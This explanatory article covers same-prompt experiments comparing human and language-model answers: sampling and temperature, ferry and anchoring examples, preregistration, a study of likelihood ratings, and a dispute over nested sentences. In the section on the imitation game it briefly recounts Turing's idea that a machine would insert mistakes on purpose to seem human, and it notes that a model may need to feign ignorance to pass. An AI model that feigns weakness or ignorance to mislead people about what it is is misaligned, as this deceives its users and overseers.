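# Comparing Human and AI Responses to Identical Prompts: What the Method Can Show about Differences in Cognition

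## What is compared when people and AI systems answer the same prompt?

A same-prompt comparison is an experiment in which people and AI systems answer the same questions, with the same instructions and answer options. The AI systems are language models ("models" for short), which are programs that learn to predict text and that developers usually train further to follow instructions. The prompt is everything a participant or model is given before answering, and an item is one question or stimulus in the experiment. Psychologists designed most of the materials to study mental processes in people that nobody can observe directly, such as how someone weighs a risk or works out a cause. Models can now take in the same materials and reply in ordinary sentences, so researchers run the experiments on them too and compare their answers with people's.

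People and AI systems may produce similar answers in very different ways, so it helps to begin with how a model turns a prompt into a reply.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During pre-training, the first stage, the network predicts the next piece of text throughout an enormous collection of writing, and a training procedure adjusts the connections whenever it predicts badly. *Language models and psychological sciences* explains that the resulting system computes a probability for every possible next word given the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are chunks of text that may be shorter or longer than a word. A common number such as 100 is often a single token.

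Suppose the text so far is "For breakfast she had" and the only possible continuations are "toast" with probability 0.6, "eggs" with 0.3 and "porridge" with 0.1. The software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the network compute new probabilities for what comes next. It repeats this many times to produce a full answer. A run is one answer from one model to one prompt, and a second run may produce a different answer.

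A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "toast" rises to about 0.78 and "porridge" falls to 0.02; at 2, the three probabilities move closer together, to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At 0, the limiting case, the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs should agree. An experimenter can use 0 to get one answer per item, but needs a higher value to get a spread of answers to compare with the spread across people.

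A network that has only been pre-trained continues text, which is not always the same as answering. Developers therefore put it through post-training. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, they train it further on chosen examples, reward outputs that human raters prefer, and, for subjects like mathematics, reward outputs that a checker can confirm as correct. The essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* points out that with post-training, models no longer learn only to predict the next token. When researchers compare human and model answers to a moral dilemma, for example, the model's answer may partly reflect what raters liked in an assistant, as well as what people write about dilemmas.

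Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the network predicts the final answer from that reasoning as well as the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without the reasoning stage answered "sugar cube" and then gave a line-by-line justification. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and answered "coffee bean".

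### How answers can reveal a hidden process

Behavioural experiments investigate hidden processes by changing something and observing how the answers change. For example, a host might wonder whether a guest judges wine by taste alone. Asking may not help, since the guest may not know. Instead, the host can pour the same wine twice, naming a low price for one glass and a high price for the other. If the guest rates the "expensive" glass higher, the price probably influenced the judgement. The difference between the ratings is called a condition effect, which is the change in answers when the experimenter alters one feature of the prompt and holds the rest fixed.

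If the expensive glass always comes second, however, guests who simply enjoy a second glass more will produce the same result, so half the guests should get the expensive glass first. Even a clean effect doesn't show how the price changes the ratings. Perhaps the wine really tastes better to guests who believe it cost more, or perhaps they are being polite. If they are being polite, the effect should shrink when they write their ratings down where the host can't see them. A claim about mechanism, the process inside a person or model that turns the prompt into the answer, usually rests on several such changes, each of which rules out a rival explanation.

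### Ability, likeness and mechanism

Researchers use this method for three purposes. Some rank ability by counting who gets more answers right. Others measure how closely a model's answers match people's, including their mistakes. Others try to infer whether the model reaches its answers the way people do. These purposes can lead to different judgments of a model, even on a single item.

One invented prompt reads, "Ferries leave a harbour every 15 minutes, the first at 9:00 and the last at 10:00. How many ferries leave?" The right answer is five, but it is tempting to divide 60 by 15 and answer four, forgetting the first ferry. A second version prints the five departure times under the question. In the imaginary results below, 100 people and 100 runs of each model answer each version, and every wrong answer is "four".

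| | Right answers, original item | Right answers, times printed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 95 |
| Model A | 100 | 100 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 |
| Model C | 25 | 60 |

Model A performs best. Model B is by far the most similar to people on the original item, since its response distribution (the full spread of answers, rather than the average) is the same as theirs. But the printed times help people a great deal, presumably because those who would have divided now count instead, and they don't help Model B, so its 40 wrong answers must have a different cause. Model C does worst on the original item but gains the same 35 points as people when the times are printed, which makes it the best candidate for sharing a mechanism with them.

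Counting is only one possible explanation. A list of five times might make "five" a likelier continuation without any counting, and researchers would need to test further versions of the item to find out. Model A's perfect record isn't evidence for or against any mechanism, because printing the times could not improve its score. Testing whether they help would require a harder item. Readers who take "human-level" as a claim about mechanism rather than ability go well beyond the data.

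The ferry item also shows why a wrong answer does not settle what someone is able to do. Most of the people who said "four" could count the departures correctly once they saw them. Cognitive scientists call what a system knows its competence and what it does on a given occasion its performance. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) explains the distinction in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, which argues for fair tests of both humans and machines. The distinction goes back to work by the linguist Noam Chomsky, which Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, date to 1965.

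Some errors are specific to models. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives the example of sums with large numbers, which models often got wrong because of how the digits were split into tokens. Splitting the numbers from right to left greatly improved the results, so the format caused some of the errors. Failures can also persist after this kind of help. Firestone recalls the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, whose trainers taught him sign language in case only his vocal tract kept him from speaking. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more believable that he really lacked the competence.

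### From the imitation game to infants and animals

The best-known proposal for comparing the answers of people and machines came from the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In his imitation game an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, at first a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. This is a test of likeness. One of Turing's specimen answers adds 34,957 and 70,764, after a pause of about 30 seconds, and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low. He expected a machine to put in mistakes on purpose, since faultless arithmetic would give it away. He also saw that a machine might do something worth calling thinking that was very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one"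 and set it aside, on the ground that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. (The figure of 70 per cent that people often quote as his pass mark belongs to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, as *Who are you?* (2026) notes.)

Models have since passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators talked with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. The model was the same in both cases, so the test measured the combined effect of the model and its instructions. Interrogators who based their decision on what a player didn't know were among the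 most accurate, which means that a more capable model can seem less human unless it feigns ignorance.

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) shifted the emphasis to how a model solves a task. Binz and Schulz treated GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, as a participant in classic psychology experiments. They began with twelve short scenarios at temperature 0. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and they classed all twelve answers as human-like, meaning either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. It judged that Linda, an outspoken and politically active woman, was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a well-known logic puzzle, it chose the right two cards to turn over, A and 7, where most people choose A and 4. That answer also counted as human-like,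 so twelve out of twelve is a generous score that includes any answer a person could have given, even when most people answer differently.

Small changes to the puzzles then undid much of this impression. When Binz and Schulz listed the same four cards in another order, GPT-3 chose A and K. In another puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten comes to mind first. GPT-3 answered ten cents, and it gave the same answer to a nonsensical version in which the bat cost a dollar more than the bat. Binz and Schulz suspected that the famous puzzles were in GPT-3's training text. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) discussed this concern in a reply, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, where they also credited Binz and Schulz with spreading the use of psychological tests on models.

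To address this problem, Binz and Schulz generated new items by program. When choosing between pairs of gambles at temperature 1, GPT-3 showed three of six known human biases, including a shift in preference when the same choice was presented as a gain or as a loss. In a task with two options of uncertain payoff, GPT-3's choices fell short of the best option by an average of 2.72 points, compared with 3.24 for people. But people deliberately try the less familiar option when they have more turns left to benefit from what they learn. GPT-3 showed no such effect, which suggests that it used a different mechanism despite its better score. In a test of causal reasoning, some of its predictions were correct, but they stayed the same when the prompt described a different causal structure. Binz and Schulz concluded that the earlier success was probably an accident.

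These scores are now out of date, though the method has lasted better than the findings. One later paper, cited in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024), already reports in its title that human-like intuitive errors had "disappeared" in ChatGPT.

More recently, researchers have borrowed methods used to study infants and animals, which cannot explain how they reach an answer. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 conference lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues for this approach with the example of Clever Hans, a German horse who tapped out answers to sums with his hoof. By 1904 Hans had convinced many experts. He could answer even when his trainer was absent, which seemed to rule out a trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested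 him with questioners who did not know the answer, and with questioners whose faces he could not see. Hans failed both tests, though neither change made the sums harder. He had been watching the questioners' faces for a small involuntary sign that it was time to stop tapping.

Animal research also has examples of the opposite error. Voudouris and colleagues describe a task in which an experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container out of a dog's sight and leaves the reward in the new place. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed the container was distracting them, and other tests now suggest dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

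Such disputes may take years, as in one that Mitchell traces from 2007. In that year's experiment, infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill, helped by one puppet and pushed down by another. They then reached for the helper and avoided the hinderer, and the experimenters inferred a preference for kindness. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the infants preferred the hinderer, and when both scenes had a bounce, they chose each puppet about equally often. The original team objected in 2015 that the new scenes had obscured the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell complains that tests of AI rarely get this kind of scrutiny.

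Some studies borrow their tests directly from research on children. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested Google's model LaMDA on developmental experiments, and *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) adapts classic infant and child studies for small models trained on the kind of language children hear. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine cognition on a much larger scale. The analogy between language models and infants or animals has limits. Infants understand a good deal before they have words, and animals do without ever having them, and researchers try to remove language from the tasks they give both. A language model starts from language, and its training data may include descriptions of the experiment.

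## How is a same-prompt experiment designed and run?

Anchoring, a well-known human bias, can illustrate each step of a same-prompt experiment. People who have just thought about a number tend to give estimates close to it, even when it is irrelevant. Suppose a researcher asks one group whether the Danube is longer or shorter than 500 kilometres, asks another group the same about 4,500 kilometres, and then asks everyone to estimate the river's length. The first group's median estimate is 1,800 kilometres and the second's is 3,400. The usual anchoring index divides the gap between the estimates (1,600) by the gap between the anchors (4,000), which gives 0.4. An index of 0 would mean that the anchor made no difference, and 1 would mean that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors. The researcher wants to know whether language models have the same bias.

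### Planning the experiment

"The same bias" could mean several things, each requiring different evidence. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends deciding which is meant before anything else. To claim only that a model anchors, the researcher has to show that the effect survives harmless changes to the prompt. To claim that the model could stand in for British adults, the researcher has to show that its estimates match theirs in both average and spread. For the claim that the model anchors by the same mental process as people, Lin would also want experiments that alter the model's internal workings and produce the predicted change in its answers. The researcher should also write down what would count against the claim. An index near 0 would refute all three claims. An index of 0.4 from estimates that hardly vary between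 runs would refute the claim about British adults but not the claim that the model anchors.

The Danube question is a poor item because a model that has learned the river's length (about 2,850 kilometres) can answer without guessing, so there is no guess for the anchor to shift. Several questions about quantities that neither people nor models are likely to have learned would work better.

Each item also needs variants that distinguish anchoring from other explanations. Some people may take the number as a hint, reasoning that nobody would mention 4,500 kilometres if the river were short. One variant could therefore explain that the number came from a roll of dice. If the index drops, treating the number as a hint probably accounted for part of the original effect. Models may read even more into such details. In Lin's example, a prompt raises a product's price from $5 to $8, and a model may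 infer that competitors have raised their prices too. Adding that other prices have stayed the same can prevent this.

Even a tightly controlled pair of variants can leave more than one explanation for a result. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) adapted the flanker task, in which participants respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore its neighbours. One key is correct for X or C, and another for B or V, so the neighbours call for the same key as the middle letter in XXCXX but not in BBCBB. Six models from 2024 were nearly perfect on strings like XXCXX but got only about 40–60% right on strings like BBCBB, where people score around 93–96%. The models may have failed to ignore the neighbours, or they may have failed to find the middle letter. A model that cannot find the middle would still get XXCXX right, since every letter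 in it leads to the same key. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which could be tested with a third version in which the model only has to name the middle letter.

The next step is to write the instructions and choose the answer format. For CogGym, Wu and colleagues use a single specification of each experiment, which their software turns into a web page for people and a prompt for models. An AI agent drafts the specification from the original materials, and a researcher compares the result with the original and sends back corrections. This takes about an hour per experiment. A single wording can still have quirks, so de Langis and colleagues combine three paraphrases of the instructions with ten layouts and run every item in all 30 versions.

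The researcher must also decide whether to give the model one item per conversation or all of them in one. Separate conversations suit the anchoring experiment, because an anchor from one question could otherwise affect the next. Other tasks only make sense as a sequence. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, participants work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and have to notice when it changes, so de Langis and colleagues ran all 102 turns in a single conversation.

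The researcher needs to report which population the people represent, the exact version of each model and the date it answered, since companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Lin advises using the programming interface rather than the chat website, which may add memories of earlier conversations. Running each prompt more times makes the model's average more precise but does not turn one model into many participants. Wu and colleagues used 10 runs per item. Lin suggests 5 to 100, or a rule such as continuing until the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends no more than 0.2 either side of it on a five-point scale. That margin is about 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so answers with a standard deviation of 0.5 need about 24 runs, and answers with a standard deviation of 1 need about 96.

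*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) describes another method for choosing the number of runs. The researchers draw two random subsets from a large pool of one model's answers and test whether the two differ. They do this 20 times at each subset size from 10 to 200, and choose the smallest size at which no test finds a significant difference. Because both subsets come from the same pool, roughly one test in twenty will find a difference by chance. At any size, all 20 tests should find no significant difference about 36% of the time, so the chosen number of runs depends largely on luck. Lin's precision rule doesn't have this problem.

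The experiment also needs a second group of people. Two groups answering the Danube question will not produce exactly the same index, and we shouldn't expect a model to match people more closely than people match each other. Comparing the two groups can also reveal mistakes in the materials. Wu and colleagues collected new human answers for 15 of their experiments and compared them with the original data, partly to check that converting an experiment had not changed it.

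### Fixing the analysis in advance

All these choices give a researcher many chances to arrive at the result they were hoping for, even unintentionally. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran an anchoring experiment with every combination of nine models, three sets of background instructions, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions, and two rules for handling outliers. This produced 2,430 designs, each of which a researcher could defend. People's anchoring index usually falls between 0.3 and 0.6, but across these designs it ranged from below 0, where estimates move away from the anchor, to above 1. Some of that range probably comes from real differences between models and from noise, rather than from the researcher's choices. Still, someone who reported only a handful of combinations could have concluded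 that models anchor like people, or that they don't anchor at all.

Vaccaro recommends preregistration, which means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. For experiments on models, this includes the exact prompts and settings, how to handle refusals and unreadable answers, and how many prompts the researcher tried along the way. The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low price makes it more necessary, because nothing else stops a researcher from trying one version after another.

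Researchers who preregister a study of people cannot already have the answers, but they can privately test an existing model before they preregister. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to the design and then running it on the next suitable model that any of the named companies releases. They tried this on tasks where they knew the truth. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so any sizeable share of "AI" verdicts had to be false. In 73.9% of cases where a combination of prompt and settings produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next. In a second task, which compared the calories in food diaries, the figure was 72.7%.

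That still lets about a quarter of the false results through. The protocol is also less suited to studying a particular existing model, because it requires waiting for a different one. A real effect may disappear in the next model because the two models differ.

### A complete study: how likely is the effect?

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models judge the likelihood of everyday events. The items have no right answers, so the study measures how similar the models' judgments are to people's rather than ability.

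Kamath and colleagues started from the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, a 2011 collection of 1,000 handwritten questions. One question says that a drought occurred in a region and asks whether it is more plausible that the crops perished or that the water became contaminated as a result. They randomly chose 105 questions about results and split each in two, which gave them 210 items. For the drought question, one item asks how likely it is that the crops perished after the drought, and the other asks the same about the contaminated water. They left out questions about causes because people's judgements of how likely a cause is are known to be complicated.

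Kamath and colleagues recruited 328 native English speakers in Britain, the United States and Canada through the online platform Prolific. Each participant rated up to 30 items on a slider from 0 ("definitely not the effect") to 100 ("definitely the effect"). A guide under the slider listed verbal equivalents for the numbers, such as "totally even chance" for 50 and "likely" for 66–84.

Before the real items, participants rated five practice items with feedback. In the first, it had rained heavily overnight, and participants rated how likely it was that the pavement was not fully dry in the early morning. A participant who answered 11, for example, was told that the effect was at least likely and had to move the slider to between 66 and 99 before going on. The experimenters then explained that the main part had no right or wrong answers. They mixed five attention checks in with the real items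 and excluded anyone who failed more than one, which left 25 to 30 ratings per item.

The eight models were Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. All are reasoning models from 2025. Each model rated every item 30 times at its default temperature, for a planned total of 50,400 ratings.

For the human baseline, 30 new participants rated a random 30 of the items. Their average ratings ranked the items in almost the same order as the original participants' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means identical order). Another 30 people rated the same items with wording closer to the models' prompt, and the correlation was 0.97.

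### What Kamath and colleagues found

People used the whole scale, with ratings clustered near the bottom, the middle and the top and plenty in between. The models' ratings clustered at the two ends and rarely fell near the middle. GPT-5 showed this pattern least, but it also rarely chose values in the very middle.

A middling average can be misleading if half the people say 5 and half say 95. Kamath and colleagues tested for this and found no item where the ratings clearly split into two groups. With fewer than 30 people per item, the test could miss a small second group, but it would probably have detected a large split. Most items with middling averages seem to be ones that many people considered uncertain.

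The models' ratings were closest to people's on items that people found very likely or very unlikely, and furthest on items in between. The second group of people matched the first about equally well across the whole scale. The effect of an item's likelihood is hard to separate from the effect of disagreement about it, because people agreed most about the items at the ends of the scale and did not closely agree that any item was of medium likelihood. The models may do badly on uncertain items because they avoid the middle of the scale, or because no single rating can represent a group that disagrees.

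The difference in spread was even more consistent. Gemini 3's 30 ratings varied less than people's ratings on all 210 items, and the other models' ratings almost never varied more than people's. Pooling the ratings of all eight models brought them closer to the human distribution, but the second group of people's ratings were still closer.

Kamath and colleagues then tried to make the models vary more, using the 30 baseline items. Raising the temperature increased variety, but many answers turned into endless strings of random text before the variety reached human levels. They also gave the model a different persona for each of its 30 runs. One set used characters such as a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit who was close to retirement, and another described personalities, such as someone imaginative who sometimes doubts themselves. The personas sometimes added a little variation, but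 never as much as real people showed. Longer reasoning did not significantly change any model's median rating on any item.

A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same number in all 30 runs for a typical item, and at low and medium reasoning settings it returned no reasoning. Kamath and colleagues suspected that it had skipped the reasoning stage because the questions looked easy, and they left the model out of the main analysis.

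They also checked whether models reason for longer on the items that people find harder. Grok 4.1 Fast does not show its reasoning, which left seven models. The length of Gemini 3's reasoning correlated at 0.50 with how much people disagreed about an item, and the correlations for the other six models ranged from 0.14 to 0.36. The correlation with how long people took to answer was weaker, ranging from −0.02 for GLM-4.6 to 0.25 for Qwen3.

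The weak link with response time is poor evidence that different items are difficult for the models than for people, because people's response times are a rough measure of difficulty. They include the time spent reading the item and moving the slider, and they correlated only 0.31 with human disagreement. Gemini 3's reasoning length correlated more strongly with human disagreement than human response times did.

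### Did people and models do the same task?

Kamath and colleagues print the models' full prompt and pictures of the screens that participants saw, so readers can compare the two.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Situations and possible effects | All 210 pairs, shared out among participants | All 210 pairs |
| Scale and guide to the numbers | 0 to 100, with guide | The same |
| Practice | Five items with feedback | None |
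| Advice about uncertainty | Yes, on the practice screens | None |
| Order | Up to 30 items in a row, shuffled | One item per prompt |
| Answer | Slider | Written number |
| Reasoning before the answer | Unrecorded | Written out, up to a limit |
| Exclusions | Anyone who failed more than one attention check | Claude Opus 4.6, for lack of reasoning and variation |

The most serious mismatch is that only people completed practice items. These items covered the low, middle and high parts of the scale, and anyone who answered outside the expected range was corrected. People therefore learned that middling answers were acceptable, while the models had only the written guide for this. The practice screens also included advice to consider other possible effects and a note that some situations call for more uncertain answers. Either could have drawn people towards the middle of the scale, where the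 models' ratings are missing.

Some of this advice might have made little difference to the models. Kamath and colleagues read 100 samples of the models' reasoning and found that 90 already included alternatives. After a premise about a flat bicycle tyre, for example, Kimi K2's reasoning listed pumping it up, replacing it, or taking it to a shop as things the owner might do. But a model can list alternatives and still give an answer of 90, which the advice might have lowered.

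The second validation round does not show whether practice explains part of the gap between people and models in how often they use the middle of the scale. It brought the wording people saw closer to the models' prompt but otherwise repeated the original experiment, including the practice. To find out, researchers could put the five practice items and their feedback into the models' prompt, or ask a new group of people to rate the items without practice. If the models then used the middle of the scale more, or the people used it less, practice would explain part of the gap.

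Practice is less of a threat to the finding about variation. Feedback on the scale should make people's ratings more alike, so without it they would probably have varied even more. The slider, however, can add variation to people's ratings. Two people who both think "about 70" may leave the slider at 68 and 73, while a model can write 70 every time. This imprecision matters most for items where people nearly agree, because it may account for much of the spread in their ratings.

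The order of the items could also add to the spread in human ratings. Someone who has just rated a near-certain event may rate the next one lower by comparison, and this effect would vary between participants because each saw a different order. The models rated each item without seeing any others. To check whether order matters, researchers could look at the ratings people gave to their first item, or show the models 30 items in a row.

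The limits on reasoning mostly affect the comparison with response times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 had a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, and the other models that offered an effort setting ran at medium. A limit shortens the longest reasoning and can hide part of the relationship between reasoning length and difficulty. It probably didn't affect the ratings, because longer reasoning left the medians unchanged.

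Leaving out Claude Opus 4.6 cannot have created the finding that models vary too little, because including it would have made the difference larger. Still, the omission shows why researchers should preregister how they will handle a model whose answers never change.

### Advice that changes a design

The psychologist Anna Ivanova makes 14 recommendations for studies like this one in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (2024). Several would change how a researcher designs an experiment. Georgia Tech's *How to evaluate the cognitive abilities of LLMs* (2025) announced their publication in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

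Ivanova recommends testing people and models under similar conditions, and justifying and highlighting any differences. If people get instructions or training, models should get them too. By this standard, Kamath and colleagues should have given their models the practice items or explained why they didn't. The mismatch is visible in their appendices, but they don't list it as a limitation. Ivanova also wants researchers to test people on the exact items and wording instead of assuming that people would do well. Kamath and colleagues did this testing thoroughly.

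Ivanova also recommends thinking of shortcuts a model could use and adding control conditions that would expose them. Her example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions that seem to require knowledge of the world. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it's too small", and the question is what is too small. By 2020 models answered more than 90% of such questions correctly. Other researchers then deleted the first half of the sentences, which left nothing to indicate the right answer. Models still did better than chance, so some of their success came from associations between words.

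The same control would work in Kamath and colleagues' study. People and models could rate how likely it is that "the crops perished" without first reading about the drought. If a model gave the same rating with and without the drought, its rating would depend only on how plausible the effect sounds.

Ivanova also warns against using famous test items, such as the puzzles that Binz and Schulz first gave GPT-3, even if a word or two is changed. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their source questions are probably in most models' training data. They argue that the original answers don't give away the new ratings. That is reasonable, but familiar sentences could still affect how a model responds. Writing new items would avoid the problem, but it takes time. The original Winograd set had fewer than 300 questions, all written by scholars. A later set of thousands, written by online workers,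 contained typing errors and some dubious assumptions, such as that someone who is good at maths is likely to be a professor. Items written by a model may also be unusually easy for that model.

The choice of answer format can make scoring easier. If participants write freely, researchers have to score thousands of answers, and many use another model to do it. Ivanova points out that a question that is hard to answer may also be hard to score, so the scoring model may make mistakes on the same questions as the model being tested. She recommends using a different type of model as the scorer and checking its scores against human scores on both easy and hard items. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a number.

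She also recommends using several tests of the same ability, with different content and formats, because any one test may contain an unnoticed loophole. For example, a researcher studying judgements of likelihood could add a task in which people and models bet on outcomes, and see whether the models still avoid middling odds.

Ivanova argues that scientific studies should give priority to open models, because outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data and its owner may change or withdraw it at any time. She accepts that closed models are still worth testing, since they are often the most capable and people rely on them. Kamath and colleagues used both kinds. Anyone can download the four open models, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, and repeat that half of the experiment years from now, although their developers have not published the full training text.

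## Does identical wording give people and AI systems the same task?

Even if Kamath and colleagues had given their models the same practice as people, people and models might still have faced different tasks, because they draw on different backgrounds when they read.

Participants in an experiment generally assume that the researcher wants their best answer, even if nobody says so. A model that has only been pre-trained has learned to continue all kinds of text, including jokes and careless forum posts, and a bare question could begin any of them. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, compares testing such a model without any context to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. Post-training makes a straight answer much more likely, but the model may still lack cues that participants get from the laboratory, the payment and the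 practice session.

The same instruction can also place different demands on memory. Someone who hears seven digits and has to repeat them backwards must hold them in mind. A model receives the digits as text that stays available while it generates its answer, so its task is closer to copying. A time limit that stops people from working through a problem step by step has no direct equivalent for a model, though a cap on the length of its reasoning may have a similar effect.

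Tasks that use pictures can also differ between people and models. A model may receive an image as numbers that encode its pixels, or as a description that someone has written. If the task is to notice that two shapes in a drawing are the same, the description "two identical stars" states the answer. A model given a long grid of numbers instead has to work out the shapes from those numbers, which a person looking at the drawing doesn't have to do.

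### Firestone's three remedies

Firestone argues that when people and machines answer differently, researchers should first check whether their different constraints explain why. He suggests giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. His examples involve image-recognition networks from before 2020, but the reasoning applies equally to language models.

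Tiny alterations to a picture can make a network mislabel it. People usually can't see these alterations, which some researchers took as evidence that people and networks process images very differently. But some alterations are too small for an ordinary screen to display, and the eye blurs others, so the information may never reach the mind. Elsayed and colleagues limited several networks in a similar way by placing a model of the human retina in front of them, then looked for alterations that still made the networks call a cat a dog. The successful alterations added visibly doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly tended to call them dogs too.

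Other networks labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, with high confidence. A person might describe the same picture as striped bars on a swirling background, but the network could only choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone therefore gave people a fixed choice too, between "crossword puzzle" and randomly drawn labels such as "bagel" and "starfish". People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. But they had far fewer labels to choose from than the network did, so the experiment shows only that the picture looks more like a crossword than like a few other things.

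Sometimes the fairest option is to give each group different materials. Psychologists who compare how species learn from rewards may use water for rats, stickers for children and money for adults, since money would not motivate a rat. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, but the researchers had chosen those patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing a network, its accuracy showed the same sudden drop, which had seemed unique to people. People and networks still relied on different parts of the picture.

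Some differences remain after all three remedies. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge simple drawings. The networks could learn to tell whether two shapes touched, but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Poor eyesight cannot explain why people did better, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone concludes that these networks really lacked something that people have.

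### The nested-sentence dispute

The next verb in "The actors that the boy behind the daughters…" should be "interrupts", not "interrupt", because its subject is "the boy". The plural nouns on either side of "the boy" make it easy to choose the wrong form. The sentence has one clause inside another, and many linguists consider the ability to build such structures (recursion) a hallmark of human language.

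In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Without asking the model a question, they gave it the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural forms of the next verb. On short versions, like "The actors that the boy…", the models almost always favoured the right form of the verb that goes with "boy". When a three-word phrase was added, as in "The actors that the boy behind the daughters…", they favoured the wrong form more often than the right one if the second noun was singular and the other two were plural. The published version, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), reports the same pattern with eight models.

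In an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, people had also found these sentences hard but done better than chance. The researchers therefore concluded that the models' grasp of grammar was brittle compared with people's.

Lampinen noticed that the people had been prepared for the task and the models had not. The people had completed 40 practice trials covering every type of sentence and received feedback after every answer throughout the experiment, while the models received only the unfinished sentence. He repeated the test with Chinchilla, a larger Google DeepMind model from 2022, and it did just as badly without preparation. He then put two complete sentences before each test sentence, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". Both are simpler than the test sentences and share no nouns or verbs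 with them. A longer prompt had eight sentences, none of them from the hardest condition.

| | Errors in the hardest condition |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla, no preparation | 92% |
| Chinchilla, two sentences | 19% |
| Chinchilla, eight sentences | 16% |
| Smaller model, two sentences | 25% |
| Smaller model, eight sentences | 22% |
| People, first attempt after practice | 54% |

With two sentences of preparation, Chinchilla made fewer errors than people in all eight combinations of singular and plural nouns. Being a better model than GPT-2 cannot alone explain this advantage, because Chinchilla got 92% wrong without preparation. When Lampinen made the sentences harder by nesting them inside one more clause, Chinchilla's error rate rose to 39%, which was still lower than people's error rate on the easier sentences.

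Lampinen suggests that a model may need examples only for the hard sentences because it has a fixed bias towards plural verbs. This bias would have little effect when the grammar strongly favours one answer, but would determine the answer when it doesn't. The examples may lead the model to assign more probability to careful grammar, enough to outweigh the bias. The 92% error rate points to some kind of bias, since guessing would produce about 50%.

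The last row of the table comes from Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data. Fifty-five people completed the experiment, and each saw the hardest type of sentence only five times after practice. The first time, they missed the error 54% of the time, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 67%. "Chance" is also harder to define for people than for the models. People had to report a grammatical violation when they noticed one, so someone reluctant to report anything would miss most violations however good their grammar was. They seemed to improve with repetition, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance. The reanalysis gives reason to doubt that people handle such sentences well from the start, but it doesn't show that they can't.

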